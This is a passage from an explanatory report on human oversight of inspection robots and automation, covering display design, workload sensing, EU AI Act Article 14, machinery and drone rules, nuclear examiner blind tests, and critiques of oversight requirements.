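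The nuclear experiments suggest that it matters where information about the automation appears. In two of them, the operators' normal displays showed the automation's activity beside the equipment concerned, and operators reported lower workload and responded faster to problems. In a third, automation started up the whole plant, and operators with additional, separate displays of its activity detected fewer irregularities in the plant and verified less information. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not easily follow the plant and the automation at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away.

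A crawler's designer might therefore show lost probe contact on the ultrasonic trace instead of on another screen. Written explanations can also be a burden. In one of the reviewed experiments, where people supervised a robot in a maze, more transparency raised their workload without improving their situation awareness or performance.

The review found no experiment based on coactive design. Overall, it supports the idea that operators benefit from seeing the machine's inner workings. Workload rose in only two experiments and did not consistently fall in the others. Better displays are therefore one of the few remedies that seem to preserve most of the workload saving.

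### Sensing workload and reallocating tasks

The remedies so far stay the same throughout a shift. Some researchers want automation to take on more work when the operator is overloaded and hand work back when the operator has too little to do. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim as keeping a person's workload within a suitable range, since too little work can be as harmful as too much.

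Such a system has to estimate workload without interrupting the person's work with a questionnaire. Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues (2022), in *Pick the Right Co-Worker*, did this with a camera that followed the head and upper body of 14 volunteers as they assembled parts with a human or robot assistant. Their software estimated mental effort from signs such as looking away from the task and returning to earlier instructions, and estimated stress from restless movement and from volunteers touching their face or body. They compared the estimates with heart and skin measurements and with questionnaires, and concluded that the method had the potential to guide a robot's behaviour.

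Xiong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Vision-Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues*, developed a similar system for people who work with a robot arm. It estimates where the person is attending, mainly from head direction, and combines this with hand movements and the robot's current action to score five kinds of demand. One score reflects frequent switches of attention, and another reflects hesitation, when the person's hands barely move during a step shared with the robot. The overall workload score is a weighted average of the five.

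Ten people with an average age of 21.6 assembled a gearbox at three levels of difficulty. Their average rating of their own workload rose with difficulty, from 6.75 to 8.45. The camera's overall score was significantly associated with heart measurements in seven of the nine people with complete data.

This support is weaker than it sounds because Xiong and colleagues published only a p-value for each person, not the direction or strength of the association. The seven could therefore include some people whose camera score rose with heart activity and others whose score fell as heart activity rose. One of the p-values is negative, which is impossible. Xiong and colleagues describe the score as an indicator based on behaviour, not a direct measurement of workload.

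The method may also transfer poorly to inspection. In assembly, a person turns from the parts to the instructions to the robot, and a camera can record these movements. A technician reading ultrasonic data may look at one screen for an hour and barely move. The students in the circuit board experiment moved their viewing window over nearly the whole image and still missed defects, so a camera-based system could easily have classified them as attentive.

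#### From a workload estimate to better oversight

An accurate estimate improves oversight only if the system uses it well. Xiong and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether a robot that adapts to their indicators would improve collaboration. They describe another 2026 system, by Manzardo and colleagues, that adjusts a robot's speed and path according to the person's gaze and pupil size. Slowing down at the right moment may make a robot more comfortable to work with, but it may not help the person notice the robot's mistakes.

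Evidence is mixed on whether relieving a busy operator would help. Participants in the 2025 air traffic experiment missed more conflicts when their workload was higher than usual, but those in the same researchers' earlier experiment did not. The simulated office experiment suggested that taking work away can also reduce what the operator knows.

Using a sensor to time the return of tasks to the operator would also have to work better than a fixed schedule. Parasuraman and colleagues improved monitoring in 1996 with a single 10-minute manual period at a preset time. A fair test would compare how many of the robot's errors three groups caught. One group would take tasks back when the sensor triggered a handover, the second would do so for the same total time on a fixed schedule, and the third would keep the automation on throughout. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70%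 in the share of errors caught, researchers would need about 350 errors per group. If each operator met six errors, that would mean about 60 operators per group, and more if some operators were much better than others.

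## Legal requirements for human oversight and the evidence behind them

A company can choose whether to plant flaws or schedule manual practice, but the law may require a person to oversee the robot. Some rules require a person to be present, with enough information and control to step in. Others require proof, usually from a test, that the person detects errors. European rules for AI and machinery are mostly of the first kind, while US rules for nuclear inspection have required examiners to prove they can find flaws.

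### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to systems that it classes as high-risk. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must enable the overseer to do five things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

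| What the overseer must be able to do | Example from a tank inspection |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that the software is weak near welds, and noticing that it has stopped marking anything |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remembering that a "harmless" label can discourage a second look |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that a red patch means a low thickness reading, not a confirmed flaw |
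| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Reporting a crack that the software labelled as weld geometry |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halting the crawler without dropping it |

The item on automation bias requires only awareness, which is weak protection, since a warning alone left most people in the spacecraft experiment unprepared for the aid's first miss. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, also find the item out of place, because the list names one psychological problem and leaves out others, such as exhaustion and poor motivation. They point out that the list covers the system's output but not its input. For example, a technician may fully understand a mark without knowing that the probe was barely touching the steel.

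Article 26 separately requires the company that uses the system to give the oversight role to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a detection rate or requires anyone to test the overseer. Article 14 requires a second person only for the remote identification of people by face or other biometric data, where at least two people must separately confirm a match.

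A more general duty to train staff about AI became weaker in July 2026. The law now requires companies to support their staff's "AI literacy", but not to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

### When an inspection robot is high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under certain EU safety laws and needs assessment by an outside body. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

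The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The term now covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. It excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control or automation. The probable results for four systems are as follows.

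| System | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Polyp-detection software | High-risk | It is a medical device that normally needs outside assessment |
| Machine-learning software that keeps a crawler from hitting workers | High-risk, but mainly under machinery law | It is a safety component of a machine |
| Software that marks cracks in a gas main | Unclear | A missed crack could endanger people, but the provider may describe the software as a quality-control aid |
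| Software that marks scratches on circuit boards | Not high-risk | Its purpose is quality control, and a missed scratch rarely endangers anyone |

The gas main software might also qualify for an exemption for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work. A provider could argue that marking cracks is preparatory because a technician confirms every mark. The technician's checks would then help exempt the software from the article meant to make the technician's oversight effective. The provider would still have to document its reasoning.

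No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The duty was due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for products. The European Union postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of Article 14. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

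Designs already on sale when the new duties take effect have longer to comply. For example, a provider that first sells a polyp-detection system in July 2028 can keep selling the same model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

### The Machinery Regulation

A self-driving crawler is a machine as well as an AI system. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the European Union's Machinery Directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

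Its Annex III is more concrete about human control than Article 14. A machine that works with varying autonomy must stay within its defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. Where relevant, it must also communicate to operators what it is going to do and why, which resembles the predictability that coactive design requires.

Mobile machines that drive themselves must have a supervisory function that lets a remote supervisor receive information from the machine and stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The information must give a complete and accurate view of the machine's movement and warn the supervisor of danger. The machine must not be able to run when the function is off.

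These rules rely heavily on the machine to detect problems, which is sensible given how poorly people monitor. But a machine can't warn of a danger it hasn't detected. The rules also protect people from the machine but don't cover the quality of its inspection, so a crawler that skips a strip of weld without hurting anyone could meet all of them.

The July 2026 amendment removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 14. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The provisions it must carry over include Article 14 but not Article 26, so the new requirements may omit the duty to appoint competent overseers. General workplace law still requires employers to train people who use machinery. EUROGIP notes that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

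### Drones beyond the operator's sight

Drones that inspect power lines or long bridges are most useful when they can fly out of sight. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) current Part 107 rules, a pilot or a chain of observers must normally keep the drone in view. Most commercial flights out of view need an individual waiver, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. Part 107 also limits each pilot to one aircraft at a time unless the FAA waives the limit.

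In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) describes permits for lower-risk work that would limit the aircraft's weight, the size of the fleet and the population density of the area below. The proposed fleet limit for aerial surveying, which includes inspection, was 25 active aircraft.

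The limit of 25 drones applies to each company. The proposal set no fixed number of drones per person, so that ratio would depend largely on the system and the company's procedures. By the fan-out formula, one person could keep 25 drones going only if each needed attention no more than 4% of the time. At 4%, the person would have no time left to check drones that seemed fine.

The FAA also proposed to drop the requirement for an individual pilot's certificate. According to DroneXL's *New FAA drone rules Part 108 explained* (2025), the FAA reasoned that greater autonomy changes the pilot's role, and supervisors are expected to have "very little to no involvement" in flights. This reasoning is consistent as long as the aircraft can handle its own emergencies. If it sometimes needs a person's help, Bainbridge's argument that operators are left with the hard tasks supports keeping the requirement.

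The final Part 108 rule is due by 7 December 2026. Ryan (2026) reported on 3 December, in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, that it had been under White House review since 10 July. Until a final rule takes effect, companies must work under Part 107 and its waivers.

### Blind tests for nuclear examiners

In 1999 the NRC began to require US nuclear plants to use ultrasonic procedures, equipment and examiners that had passed a performance demonstration. Examiners inspect specimens without knowing which ones contain flaws, and the testers compare their answers with the actual flaws. Procedures are tested too because even an excellent examiner will miss a crack if the probe is at the wrong angle. The NRC also required examiners to practice on cracked specimens for eight hours a year, and to complete that practice within the six months before they worked at a plant. European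 plants often combine blind tests of examiners with a written technical case for the procedure.

How much a pass proves depends on the number of flaws. Suppose a test has ten flaws and the pass mark is eight. An examiner who finds a share *p* of such flaws in the long run passes with probability

P(pass) = 45*p*⁸(1 − *p*)² + 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰

| Share of flaws the examiner finds in the long run | Chance of passing | Chance of passing if one retake is allowed |
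|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | Over 99% |
| 80% | 68% | 90% |
| 70% | 38% | 62% |
| 60% | 17% | 31% |

An examiner who misses three flaws in ten would therefore probably pass within two attempts. A stricter test could require examiners to find all 29 of 29 flaws. Someone who finds less than 90% of flaws would have under a 5% chance of passing (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). But an examiner who finds 95% would fail about three times in four.

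A blind test also measures how well people perform when they know that the specimens contain flaws and that somebody will mark their answers. The analysts at Shearon Harris and Palisades had all qualified but still missed real cracks.

For oversight of software, the larger gap is that an examiner who passes a test without the software has not shown that they can catch its mistakes. The students who checked circuit boards after the robot might have done as well as the others if the researchers had tested them without it. A plant that adds flaw-marking software would also need to test its examiners with the software.

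### Green's objection to oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that they all assume abilities that people mostly lack.

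Organizations can easily satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody approve whatever the computer recommends. Giving that person real discretion may not help, because people are poor at telling which recommendations are wrong. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode advice to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Even the usual measures for making oversight "meaningful", such as explaining the algorithm's output, sometimes made people trust wrong advice more.

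Green also argues that such rules do harm by making a flawed system look safe and by moving blame from the people who chose the system to the person using it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. In the Tempe crash, an example closer to robotics, prosecutors charged the car's operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge Uber, despite the safeguards it had switched off.

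The argument about blame applies better to inspection than the argument about ability. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions about people, where even experts may disagree about the right decision. A weld either has a crack or does not, and a technician can often look again. Checking also helped in the circuit board experiment, where students caught most of the defects the robot missed. But Bertović's trainees made the software's measurements worse, much as Green would expect.

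Green wants to keep people involved, but he proposes that a government agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. Researchers would test the oversight on laypeople in a laboratory and then on practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring it after adoption. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the agency could use the algorithm. Without good evidence, the default would be to assume that oversight fails. When Green wrote, none of the 41 policies required testing people and the algorithm together before use.

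### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues accept that human oversight often fails, but they think it is too early to dismiss it because neither laws nor critics have defined "effective" oversight. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this reliably only under four conditions.

- **Causal power:** the person can change what the system does, or at least its effects. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option".
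- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose a useful response.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes being able to stay attentive.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk and has no conflicting interest that gets in the way.

The conditions expose different weaknesses depending on whether the robot flags defects for a person to confirm or makes the decisions and leaves the exceptions to a person.

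| Condition | The robot flags and the person confirms | The robot decides and the person handles exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Missing in part if the technician can reject marks but not add any | Missing in part if the system files "no defect" results before anyone can reopen them |
| Epistemic access | Good for marked places, poor for the rest unless the technician also sees the unmarked scans | Limited to the cases the robot finds doubtful, so confident mistakes stay hidden |
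| Self-control | At risk when most marks are false and rejecting them becomes a habit | At risk because long periods pass without an exception |
| Fitting intentions | Weaker if the technician has to write a report to overrule the software but not to accept it | Weaker if the same person has to keep the plant running |

Knowledge is the hardest condition to meet when the robot decides. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which software produces a set of possible answers that has a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has one answer, the software acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses. A technician would see an echo labelled "crack or weld geometry" but not one labelled only "weld geometry". If the chosen probability is 95%, up to 5% of the sets could leave out the right answer, and nobody would check the sets that contained only a single wrong answer.

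Self-control depends more on the job than on the individual. Sterz and colleagues count oversight of a fleet of self-driving vehicles as ineffective if it is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that more motivating and satisfying work could also make fitting intentions more likely. For a crawler operator, this might mean planning the route and judging some of the scans instead of only waiting for an alarm.

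The conditions also partly answer Green's worry about blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have power, knowledge and self-control. By this standard, it would be wrong to blame a technician for missing a crack in a scan that the software never showed them. The Tempe crash is harder to judge. The operator could have seen the road and braked, but people disagree about how much self-control anyone keeps after watching a car drive itself for a long time.

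The four conditions are still vague as a legal test. They require "sufficient" knowledge without saying how much is sufficient, which Sterz and colleagues defend on the grounds that different jobs need different amounts. After any missed crack, one can also easily conclude that the technician lacked one of the conditions, so the list is more useful for designing a job than for predicting how many errors a person will catch. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) usefully adds that oversight depends on whether the errors can be detected at all. A crack outside the scanned strip, for example, cannot be.

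### What proof of oversight would involve

A rule could require a company to test its operators together with the robot. Testers would give technicians scans with the software's marks, including known mistakes, and count how many flaws the technicians found that the software had missed and how many correct marks they removed.

Such a test needs far more flaws than an ordinary qualification. If the software misses 5% of flaws, the testers would need about 580 flaws to collect 29 natural misses. They could more practically select scans that the software is known to have got wrong, or remove some of its marks. They would also have to include every important kind of error.

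Planting a few unmarked flaws in routine work would show how the technician performs on an ordinary night shift better than a single passed test would. A small inspection company might find this expensive, and an employer could misuse the scores to blame individuals for a badly designed job. Reporting results for the robot, procedure and staff as a whole would reduce the risk of misuse.

Evidence that operators catch errors cannot replace the powers they get from rules requiring a human overseer. A technician who spots every error still cannot act on it without the authority to stop the crawler or reopen a result. Article 14 of the EU AI Act already requires oversight to be effective, but European standards bodies still have to define what that means in practice. Their standard could include a test of the operator and the system together, although a court would have the final say on whether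 meeting the standard was enough.
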